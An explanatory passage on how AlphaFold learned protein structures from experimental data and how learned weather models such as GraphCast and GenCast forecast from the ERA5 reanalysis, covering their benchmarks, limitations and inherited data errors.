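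Selective labels are common in medicine as well. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, every patient had a biopsy. In practice, doctors usually order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, so scans that a radiologist considered harmless have no tissue result. A model trained on the remaining scans can learn which suspicious ones turn out to be cancer, but it has little chance to learn about cancers that radiologists don't find suspicious. The model is trained on measured outcomes, but doctors' judgments determined which outcomes were measured. The knee study avoided this problem because its researchers recorded pain scores and X-rays for people whether or not a doctor suspected a problem with the joint.

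## How AlphaFold learned protein structures from experimental measurements

Biologists decide which proteins to study, much as doctors decide whom to biopsy, but they have no say in the shapes they find.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape that strongly affects what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* uses the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin's folded shape has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, and the iron can pick up oxygen and later release it.

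Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA, and they know billions of sequences. But measuring a single protein's shape can take months or years, so researchers spent more than 50 years trying to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, was the first program to do this regularly with almost the accuracy of an experiment.

### What the Protein Data Bank holds

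The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of measured structures. An entry is essentially a list of atoms with three coordinates for each. Most entries come from one of three methods:

- In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. From the pattern they calculate a map of where the electrons are and fit the atoms into it.
- In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the molecule, photograph them with electrons and combine the pictures.
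- In nuclear magnetic resonance, they measure how atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field and work out which atoms are close together.

The archive covered about 100,000 different proteins when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, the program's second version.

These coordinates record observations, but they include some human judgment. Parts of an electron density map can be blurry, and whoever fits the atoms has to decide where a flexible loop goes. A crystallographer can make mistakes, as a pathologist can when interpreting a biopsy, but anyone with the map can check her work.

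### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to that of the protein whose structure it has to predict. One of these databases holds about 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. The program lines up the related sequences in a table called an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

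*Starting at Go* (2023) explains that the alignment is useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. Suppose positions 15 and 80 are neighbors in the folded shape. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 15, the protein may work badly until another mutation puts a smaller one at position 80. Across thousands of species, large amino acids at one position then appear with small ones at the other. This pattern suggests that the two positions touch, although they are 65 places apart in the chain. The program can also use measured structures of a few related proteins, if there are any.

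The main part of the network keeps two tables, one for the alignment and one for every pair of positions in the chain. Over 48 blocks of computation, it repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also updates the pairs in groups of three, because distances in space have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter.)

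The last part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and shifts them step by step into place. The program runs the whole network four times, feeding each result into the next pass. It also estimates the accuracy of each part of the structure on a scale from 0 to 100.

In training, the main loss compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, it has the form

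$$L = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\lVert T_k^{-1}x_i - \hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i \right\rVert\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the measured one. $T_k$ and $\hat{T}_k$ are the predicted and measured position and orientation of piece $k$. Each term lines up the two structures at one piece and measures the distance between one atom's predicted and measured positions. The limit $d_{\max}$ stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. The alignment is necessary because a protein has no fixed position in space, and it also helps keep the network from producing mirror images.

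This formula does not depend on what any scientist expected the structure to be. If a crystallographer expected a protein to have one shape and then measured another, the network learns only the measured one.

The network also trains on a task that needs no measured structures. The researchers hide some entries in the alignment, and the network predicts them, much as a language model predicts missing words. But people write the text a language model learns from, while evolution produced these sequences and biologists only recorded them.

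### Training on its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues got high accuracy from measured structures alone, then improved it with a technique called self-distillation. They used a trained network to predict the structures of 355,993 sequences that had no measured structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained the same kind of network again from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank.

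The new network could learn from the old network's predictions because it had a harder task. It saw only part of each alignment and was trained to predict the same structure that the old network had predicted from the full one. This taught it to predict structures from less evidence and exposed it to many proteins that no laboratory had studied.

In self-distillation, as in self-play, a program produces its own training data. But AlphaFold had no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determined who won AlphaGo Zero's games, and nobody checked its 355,993 predictions by experiment. If the first network predicted a wrong structure with high confidence, the second learned the mistake. Only the measured structures in the training data could correct such mistakes.

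Self-distillation also uses synthetic data, which Sutton distrusts. It considerably improved AlphaFold's accuracy, although the network that produced the data had first learned from measurements rather than expert-written rules.

AlphaFold's training was not imitation learning, because nobody had done the task the network was learning, which was to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The Protein Data Bank records structures that crystallographers found by experiment, not guesses they made from sequences. Silver's paper with Sutton leaves out AlphaFold, although Silver co-wrote the AlphaFold paper with 33 others.

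### The blind test and the baseline

Since 1994, researchers have tested structure prediction every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, tell the organizers before they publish it. For the 2024 round, 56 groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. The organizers give competitors only the proteins' amino acid sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing who made each prediction. Because the structures are not yet public, a program can't have trained on them.

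AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020. The assessors measure error by laying the predicted chain over the measured one and finding the distances between matching atoms. On 87 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold more or less independently, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, and the next best group's was 2.8 Å. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Both error figures are root-mean-square distances that leave out the worst-fitting 5% of the chain. For all atoms, not just the backbone, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

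The difference was largest on the hardest proteins. CASP also scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how much of the chain ends up close to the right place. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) reports that on the hardest targets AlphaFold usually scored above 80, while the second-best models scored below 60. According to the article, Nick Grishin, an assessor who didn't know the group's identity, remarked during the evaluation that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow".

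Crystallographers have since confirmed AlphaFold's accuracy in another way. An X-ray detector records the strength of the scattered rays but loses information about their timing, which is also needed to calculate the electron map. Researchers can often recover this information if they already have a model close to the true structure, but a badly wrong model is no use. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models after every one from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

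The Baker group, the runner-up at CASP14 according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, also used software. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that by then, programs that learned from the Protein Data Bank had overtaken programs that modeled the folding process explicitly. Nobody predicts structures this accurately unaided, so the relevant comparison is with the best existing program, whose error AlphaFold cut by about two thirds.

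### How close a prediction comes to an experiment

Experts at measuring protein structures supplied AlphaFold's training data. When they have a crystal of a protein, they have information that AlphaFold lacks, so it would not be surprising if they were still more accurate. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are, using recently solved crystal structures.

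Two experiments on the same protein don't agree exactly, because the protein bends a little and its neighbors in a crystal push on it. So, as a baseline, they also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal.

| Measure | AlphaFold prediction and measured structure | Two crystal structures of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
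| Median difference along the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same after removing gradual distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that the experimental data rule out | 7% | 2% |

Side chains are the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. The second row means that AlphaFold usually gets each small region right but slightly bends the protein as a whole, so distant parts end up too near or too far from each other.

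Terwilliger and colleagues found that published structures matched electron density maps better than AlphaFold's predictions did, with average correlations of 0.86 and 0.56. Some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published structures, which are poorly defined in places. The maps were calculated without the published structures but with the help of AlphaFold predictions, which if anything should have favored AlphaFold.

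The comparison is still slightly unfair to AlphaFold, because the test proteins had structures that were relatively difficult to determine, whereas the crystal pairs were all high-resolution structures. Whether the remaining error matters depends on the use. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites studies in which researchers searched for drug-like molecules that bind to a protein. They found about as many molecules, of about the same quality, with AlphaFold 2's predicted structures as with measured ones.

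The variation between crystals gives a rough idea of the noise floor. Suppose each crystal structure $x$ is the protein's typical shape $\mu$ plus an independent deviation of size $\sigma$ due to that crystal. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_1 - \mu \rVert^2 = \sigma^2$$

Two crystal structures of the same protein usually differ more from each other than either does from the protein's typical shape. If they differ by 0.6 Å, a program that always predicted the typical shape would be off by only about 0.6/√2, or 0.4 Å. So a perfect predictor that knew only the sequence should match a new crystal structure better than an earlier crystal structure does. This calculation is simplified, since real deviations aren't independent and the 0.6 Å is a median. But it suggests that AlphaFold 2 had room to improve, and that the limit on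 accuracy depends on how much protein structures vary rather than on how well anyone can predict them.

AlphaFold's predictions are in some respects better than the structures it learned from. About 1.5% of the side chains in the published structures had a geometry that is very rare in proteins, compared with 0.2% in the predictions. Crystallographers' mistakes are scattered, and a network trained on all their structures tends not to repeat them, much as a model of many weak chess players can avoid their individual blunders. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures of poorer quality. They suggest that disagreements could help researchers find errors in the experiments.

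### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 adds little accuracy. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of environmental DNA, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Viral proteins are often difficult for AlphaFold because many have few known relatives.

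Proteins that take more than one shape cause a different problem, because the sequence alone doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a loop is in one place in 70% of measured structures and 10 Å away in the other 30%. A network trained on squared error would do best by putting it 3 Å from the common position, where the loop never is. AlphaFold's loss uses unsquared distances instead, so the best single answer is roughly the common position. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This can work surprisingly well. In one CASP14 protein, the network correctly arranged the side chains that hold a zinc ion, although it doesn't predict the ion. But the prediction will be wrong whenever the protein is in its less common shape.

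One target in CASP16, the 2024 round, was a fragment of a viral protein whose boundary cut through the middle of a domain. The experiment showed that the leftover piece of the domain folded back and joined the rest of the fragment. Most programs predicted that it would stick out as a straight helix, as it appears to do in the uncut protein. Yuan and colleagues suspect that current methods overlook the effects of such cuts. Other targets changed shape when they attached to a partner, so to get them right, programs had to predict the whole assembly correctly.

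Antibodies are among the hardest cases because an antibody and the molecule it attaches to haven't evolved together over millions of years, so the alignment contains little evidence about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets made of several chains, especially antibody targets, were highly challenging, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of these challenging targets correctly.

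Researchers also disagree about whether these programs have learned the physics that makes molecules bind. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested programs that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. The researchers changed the amino acids in the binding site, or the chemical groups on the small molecule, so that the two should no longer fit. The programs often left the molecule in its original place, even where it would now be repelled or have no room, and only sometimes moved it partly out of the binding site.

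This is probably partly because the archive contains few cases of failed binding. If a molecule doesn't bind to a protein, there is usually no complex to crystallize, so a program trains on many occupied pockets and few vacated ones. This is the closest that protein data comes to the selective-labels problem in bail records.

The programs have learned more than a list of known shapes, though. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula for them. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 and its successor AlphaFold 3 can accurately predict a small fraction of natural proteins with no alignment, which they take as a sign that the programs have learned some general rules of folding. Those rules evidently describe how a chain folds better than they describe how it responds to a change.

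### From AlphaFold 3 to CASP17

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind at first kept the model's weights secret, and competitors such as Chai, Boltz and OpenFold have since built similar programs.

At CASP16, groups that used AlphaFold 3 did better than groups that used only AlphaFold 2, by a small but statistically significant margin. The best predictions for single domains got the overall fold right for every target. Yuan and colleagues call single-domain prediction nearly solved and describe the improvement over the previous round as subtle.

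The organizers of the next round were less satisfied. CASP (2026) writes that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau" and that deep learning still falls short on antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA, large assemblies and proteins with few relatives, among other areas.

A plateau in accuracy can have causes other than a cap. For single domains, accuracy has probably levelled off because prediction errors are nearly as small as the differences between experiments, which leaves little to gain. For drug-like molecules, a shortage of measurements seems to explain at least part of the plateau. The Protein Data Bank has relatively few examples of proteins bound to these molecules, but drug companies have many in private archives. A group of these companies trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their own structures, and it did much better than models trained on public data, according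 to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which relays a report in *Nature*. More measurements raised the accuracy, though the companies' data may also have resembled the test cases more closely.

Antibody predictions may be improving too. Geodesic Intelligence says its program NovaAtom-Lite succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. A blind test would be more convincing than the company's own figures.

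The assessors presented the CASP17 results in Rome at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single chains and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

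### What scientists chose and what they built

Someone who believes in a human-level cap could object that AlphaFold depended on human judgment. Scientists chose which proteins to measure, interpreted the electron density maps, and designed the network around what they knew about proteins.

The choice of which proteins to measure does limit AlphaFold. Biologists have measured more of the proteins that crystallize easily or matter to medicine, and fewer of those that sit in cell membranes, which CASP17 lists as a weakness. AlphaFold gives a very high confidence score to 36% of the amino acids in human proteins, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*, though many of the low scores probably belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. But the gaps in the measurements don't depend on how well biologists could predict the missing structures. Similarly, a weather archive with no stations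 in the Sahara would make forecasts there worse, however skilled at forecasting the people who chose the sites were.

Mistakes in interpreting the maps limit AlphaFold's accuracy only if crystallographers all make the same ones. For example, if they always misplaced a certain kind of blurry loop in the same way, the network would learn that error. The 0.86 correlation with independently calculated maps makes large errors of this kind unlikely, at least for well-measured crystals.

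AlphaFold's design is a better objection, because it contains human knowledge. Scientists worked out that amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, and Jumper and colleagues built the geometry of three-dimensional space into the network. They credit this with letting it learn far more efficiently from a small archive. Sutton expects methods that rely on more computation to overtake designs like this.

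But these are general facts about proteins and space that don't specify the shape of any particular protein, and the people who knew them couldn't predict one. AlphaFold's design also isn't the only one that works. The 3-track paper described a different network that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within about a year of CASP14. As a final step, AlphaFold 2 adjusts its prediction with a conventional physics formula that people wrote. This adjustment removes small violations of chemistry but doesn't make the structure more accurate.

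Recent tests of language models give an idea of how much a model can do with written knowledge and no training on coordinates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that they matched or beat specialized programs on many tasks. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and an unreleased model scored 0.38, while ESMFold2, a specialized program, scored 0.93, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*.

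Those language models have presumably read most of what biologists have written about folding. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it trained them on, and because the scores are rising from one generation to the next. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write their own code to predict structures. According to a machine-written summary published alongside the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't.

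## How weather models learned to forecast from recorded weather

Biologists have to run an experiment to get each protein structure, but weather instruments take readings continuously, so weather archives are enormous. They are also harder to classify than protein structures, because the archive that most learned weather models train on is partly the output of a physics simulation. A closely related simulation produces the forecasts that those models have to beat.

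### Forecasting by solving equations

For decades, weather services have relied on numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. Equations for motion, heat and moisture determine how these values change over the next few minutes, and the computer repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. One small part of the equations covers air that blows in from elsewhere:

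$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $u$ is the wind's eastward speed, and $x$ is distance east. If the wind blows east at 36 kilometers an hour and the air 36 kilometers to the west is 2°C warmer, this term adds 2°C to a town's temperature over the next hour. The grid can't represent clouds and gusts smaller than one of its boxes, so experts write approximate formulas for their effects.

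The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the leading forecasts of this kind. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report that ECMWF's best single forecast, HRES, covered ten days on a grid with points roughly 10 kilometers apart and took about an hour to run. They note that faster computers make such forecasts more accurate but larger archives of past weather don't. To improve the simulation, experts have to devise better equations and approximations.

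Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs ENS, an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of them predict rain in Paris on Friday, the chance of rain is about 30%.

### How ERA5 combines measurements with a simulation

A simulation needs a starting value for every box, but most boxes contain no instruments. Weather services fill the gaps by combining the latest observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. The result is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats this for past decades with a single version of the software to produce a consistent record.

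The reanalysis that most learned models use is ECMWF's ERA5. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, describe how it works. It uses the simulation that ECMWF ran in 2016, on a 31-kilometer grid, and handles the observations in 12-hour windows. For each window, the software runs the simulation from the short forecast, calculates what every instrument should have measured, and compares this with the actual readings. It then adjusts the starting state to reduce the differences. Leaving out corrections for faulty instruments, it looks for the state $x$ that minimizes

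$$J(x) = (x - x_b)^{\top} B^{-1} (x - x_b) + (y_o - H(x))^{\top} R^{-1} (y_o - H(x))$$

Here $x_b$ is the short forecast, $y_o$ is the list of observations, and $H(x)$ is what the instruments would have measured if the simulation had started from $x$. $B$ and $R$ describe how large the errors in the forecast and in the observations usually are.

For a single temperature, the analysis is a weighted average of the forecast and the measurement. Suppose the short forecast for a valley is 18°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 20°C with a typical error of 0.5°C. The weights depend on the squares of these errors, so the thermometer gets 80% of the weight and the analysis is 19.6°C. Without a thermometer in or near the valley, the analysis would stay at 18°C. How close ERA5 is to a measurement, rather than a program's output, therefore varies from place to place.

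### GraphCast, step by step

GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to forecast from ERA5 without any equations of the atmosphere. Its input is the current state of the world's weather and the state six hours earlier. Each state covers a grid of 1,038,240 points about 28 kilometers apart at the equator. Each point has 5 values for the surface and 6 for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere, which makes about 236 million numbers per state.

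The network first transfers these numbers to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Links of many lengths connect the mesh points, and in each of 16 rounds, every point combines its information with that of the points linked to it. The long links let a storm over Canada affect the forecast for Ireland within a few rounds. The network then transfers the result back to the grid as a change to the current state, and adding that change gives the forecast for six hours later.

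To forecast further ahead, the program feeds this prediction back in as if it were the current weather. After 40 repetitions, it reaches ten days. Errors accumulate along the way, so Lam and colleagues trained the network on several steps at once, with a loss of the form

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} w_i\left(\hat{x}_{n,i} - x_{n,i}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{n,i}$ is the prediction of value $i$ after $n$ steps, $x_{n,i}$ is the value in ERA5, and $w_i$ is a weight that is smaller high in the atmosphere. They raised $N$ gradually from 1 to 12, or from six hours to three days. Training on the years 1979 to 2017 took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. A ten-day forecast then takes less than a minute on one chip.

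Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018. They defined 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), such as the temperature at a certain height three days ahead. GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES on 90.3% of them. For one standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, its error was about 7% to 14% smaller.

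HRES beat GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, far above the weather, where GraphCast's training loss gave errors little weight. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets, although this result is less impressive because it excludes levels where GraphCast lost.

The researchers compared GraphCast's forecasts with ERA5 and HRES's forecasts with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current weather that HRES starts from. Because they compared each system with the kind of data it starts from, HRES did not lose points for small differences between the two datasets. They also made sure neither system started from data that included more future observations than the other's.

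### Why squared error blurs a forecast

A model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which can be something that never happens. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting or missing a town tomorrow, with winds of 30 meters per second if it hits and 10 if it misses. A forecast of 20 is certain to be wrong by 10, for a squared error of 100. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average squared error of 200. The model therefore learns to predict 20, even though the wind will be either 10 or 30.

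On a map, this looks like blurring. When the storm could be in several places, the network predicts a weak, wide storm that covers all of them. The blurring grows with lead time because the storm's possible positions spread out.

A simulation such as HRES produces one of the possible outcomes rather than their mean. Even with perfect physics, a single outcome drawn at random from the true possibilities has twice the average squared error of their mean, for the same reason that two crystals of a protein differ more from each other than from the protein's typical shape. GraphCast could therefore have scored better than HRES partly because its forecasts were blurred.

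Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring each forecast by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring explains little of how often it did better.

Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. If the wind will blow at 20 meters per second from either the west or the east, the average of the two is no wind. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average for this reason.

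### GenCast's ensembles

GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids blurring by producing many possible forecasts instead of their average. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and it refines random noise step by step into a weather state 12 hours ahead that fits the two previous states. Different noise leads to a different state. In the storm example, some runs would put the storm over the town and others out at sea, but each would show a sharp storm in one place. Repeating this process 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, which takes about eight minutes on one chip.

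Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and compared it with ENS on the weather of 2019, using 50 forecasts from each. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. In the storm example, an ensemble split evenly between 10 and 30 scores 5 whatever happens. A single forecast of 20 always scores 10, and a single forecast of 30 scores 10 on average. The score therefore rewards a forecast for representing the real uncertainty, but not for averaging the possible outcomes.

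GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The range of its forecasts also usually matched the size of its errors, which users need in order to trust its probabilities. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast as the first model of its kind to significantly outperform the top physics-based ensemble at high resolution. The paper's model, FGN, which Google also calls WeatherNext 2, trains directly on the CRPS and doesn't have to refine its forecasts gradually from noise.

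In all these tests, the learned models beat a simulation that experts had improved for decades. But the tests left out the meteorologists who interpret and adjust the simulation's output before a forecast reaches the public, so the results don't show whether the learned models beat a weather service's finished forecasts.

### How a network can beat the physics in its own training data

ERA5 combines the output of ECMWF's 2016 simulation with observations, so a network trained on it can learn more than the simulation's behavior. If ERA5 contained only the output, the network would resemble the one that learned chess from Stockfish, and a perfect fit would only reproduce the simulation.

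In the valley example, suppose the simulation always forecasts 2°C too low. Combining each forecast with the thermometer reading gives an analysis only 0.4°C below the reading. A network trained on the analyses learns to predict the corrected temperature, so its forecasts are about 0.4°C too cold, while the simulation's are still 2°C too cold. The network can learn this without modeling the cause of the simulation's error, even if the people who wrote the simulation don't know the cause.

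There is some evidence that such corrections matter. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of near-surface temperature over land in 2022. One of the forecasts was a version of ENS corrected with a simple formula, fitted separately for each place to the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019. Three days ahead, the corrected ENS improved on the CRPS of the uncorrected ENS by 14%, an operational version of GenCast by 17%, and FGN by 25%. A formula with a handful of coefficients therefore achieved most of GenCast's gain, but only a little over half of FGN's. The comparison covers only temperature near the ground, where local errors are common and easy to correct, and the learned models had a larger advantage on extremes.

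The network also learns things from recorded weather that the equations handle poorly. Lam and colleagues expect learned models to capture patterns that are hard to write as explicit equations. Such patterns are likely in clouds and turbulence. It is difficult to tell how much of the gain comes from learning these patterns and how much from correcting steady errors.

### Errors that come with the archive

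A network trained on ERA5 also learns the errors that observations failed to correct. Most clearly, ERA5 understates the strength of storms. Its 31-kilometer grid partly averages away the narrow band of strongest wind around a hurricane's center. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that when Storm Egon hit northern France in January 2017, instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 meters per second, while the strongest in ERA5 was 32.7.

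Learned models reproduce this weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several of them on 178 tropical cyclones and found that GenCast and FGN tended to underestimate peak winds. Google had trained the operational versions further on ECMWF's finer operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but the winds they forecast stayed closer to ERA5's. The physics ensemble's average error in peak wind was below 10%.

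Rainfall in ERA5 is unreliable enough that Lam and colleagues left it out of their evaluation, and Price and colleagues left it out of their main results. ERA5 also smooths out valleys and mountains. Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and FGN, which had learned the finer terrain from the operational analysis. When they scored the forecasts against that analysis, both models did much better than ENS in mountains. When they scored them against ERA5, most of the advantage disappeared.

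An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat ENS when forecasts were scored against ERA5 but did worse than ENS when they were scored against the operational analysis. A learned model can therefore look better than it is if its test data share the errors of its training data.

Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both analyses also use station readings. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations and found that the learned models did better than ENS, but by a smaller margin. For record heat forecast three days ahead, FGN's advantage was 10% when measured against the stations and 24% against the operational analysis.

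ECMWF is working on a replacement, ERA6, with a 14-kilometer grid. In an early run, the maximum gust of Storm Egon was 38.7 meters per second, much closer to the measured value. ECMWF expects to publish the first part, which covers 2007 onward, toward the end of 2027. Models trained on it may produce stronger storms, but part of any improvement will come from better physics rather than more measurements.

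### Learning from the instruments directly

Some researchers want to remove the simulation altogether. GraphDOP, an ECMWF model, learns directly from satellite and ground measurements. Satellites measure radiances, the amounts of radiation that reach them at certain wavelengths, rather than temperature or humidity. A weather service normally has to work out which state of the atmosphere would explain those radiances. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that the network builds an internal representation of the atmosphere from recent measurements. It can then predict what an instrument would measure at any place and time in the forecast period, even where there is no instrument.

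GraphDOP is trained to predict instrument readings rather than estimates that a simulation helped produce. It avoids ERA5's errors but is still exposed to instrument errors, such as drift in a satellite sensor. It also has to learn how radiation relates to the weather, a relationship that ordinary analyses take from physics.

Aardvark Weather uses a single system to turn observations into a forecast. *Aardvark weather* (2024) reports that this takes about one second on four graphics chips, whereas HRES needs about 1,000 node-hours (a node is one machine in a supercomputer) to produce an analysis and a forecast. The paper reports that Aardvark outperforms operational physics-based systems on multiple tasks, which is a narrower claim than outperforming them overall.

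ECMWF has run its learned model AIFS alongside its physics simulation since 2025, and Google produces regular forecasts with GenCast and FGN. Like most learned models that weather services use in 2026, these start from an analysis that combines observations with a physics simulation, so they would have nothing to start from if ECMWF stopped running the simulation. According to Wessel and colleagues, weather services are beginning to include learned models in the blended forecasts they publish.

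### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

The most dangerous weather often has few or no precedents in the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data to test whether a model could still forecast them. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but has never been observed.

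They used FourCastNet, a learned model that trains on ERA5. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 or higher, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centers. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data with the same amount removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest class.

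The copies trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The copy trained without strong storms barely forecast a pressure below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When the researchers started its forecast from a hurricane already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. This copy was as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of hurricanes, so its usual performance would not have revealed the problem.

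Sun and colleagues then removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These versions forecast Category 5 storms in the missing region much better than the copy trained without any strong storms. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the copy trained on everything. Apparently a model can learn about Atlantic hurricanes from Pacific typhoons. But the deep low-pressure storms of the middle latitudes, which were in all the training sets, didn't help it forecast Category 5 storms, probably because they get their energy differently.

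The experiment is strong evidence about what FourCastNet can learn, because the versions differed only in their training data. It is weaker evidence about newer models, since the researchers tested a single network that gives one forecast at a time. The experiment also left a larger gap in the data than any in the real archive, which contains Category 5 storms.

### The dispute over record heat

Record-breaking weather is easier to study in bulk than hurricanes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang (not the Zhang of the chess experiments), Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid point and calendar month, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020, there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991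 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, though one heatwave can account for thousands of cases.

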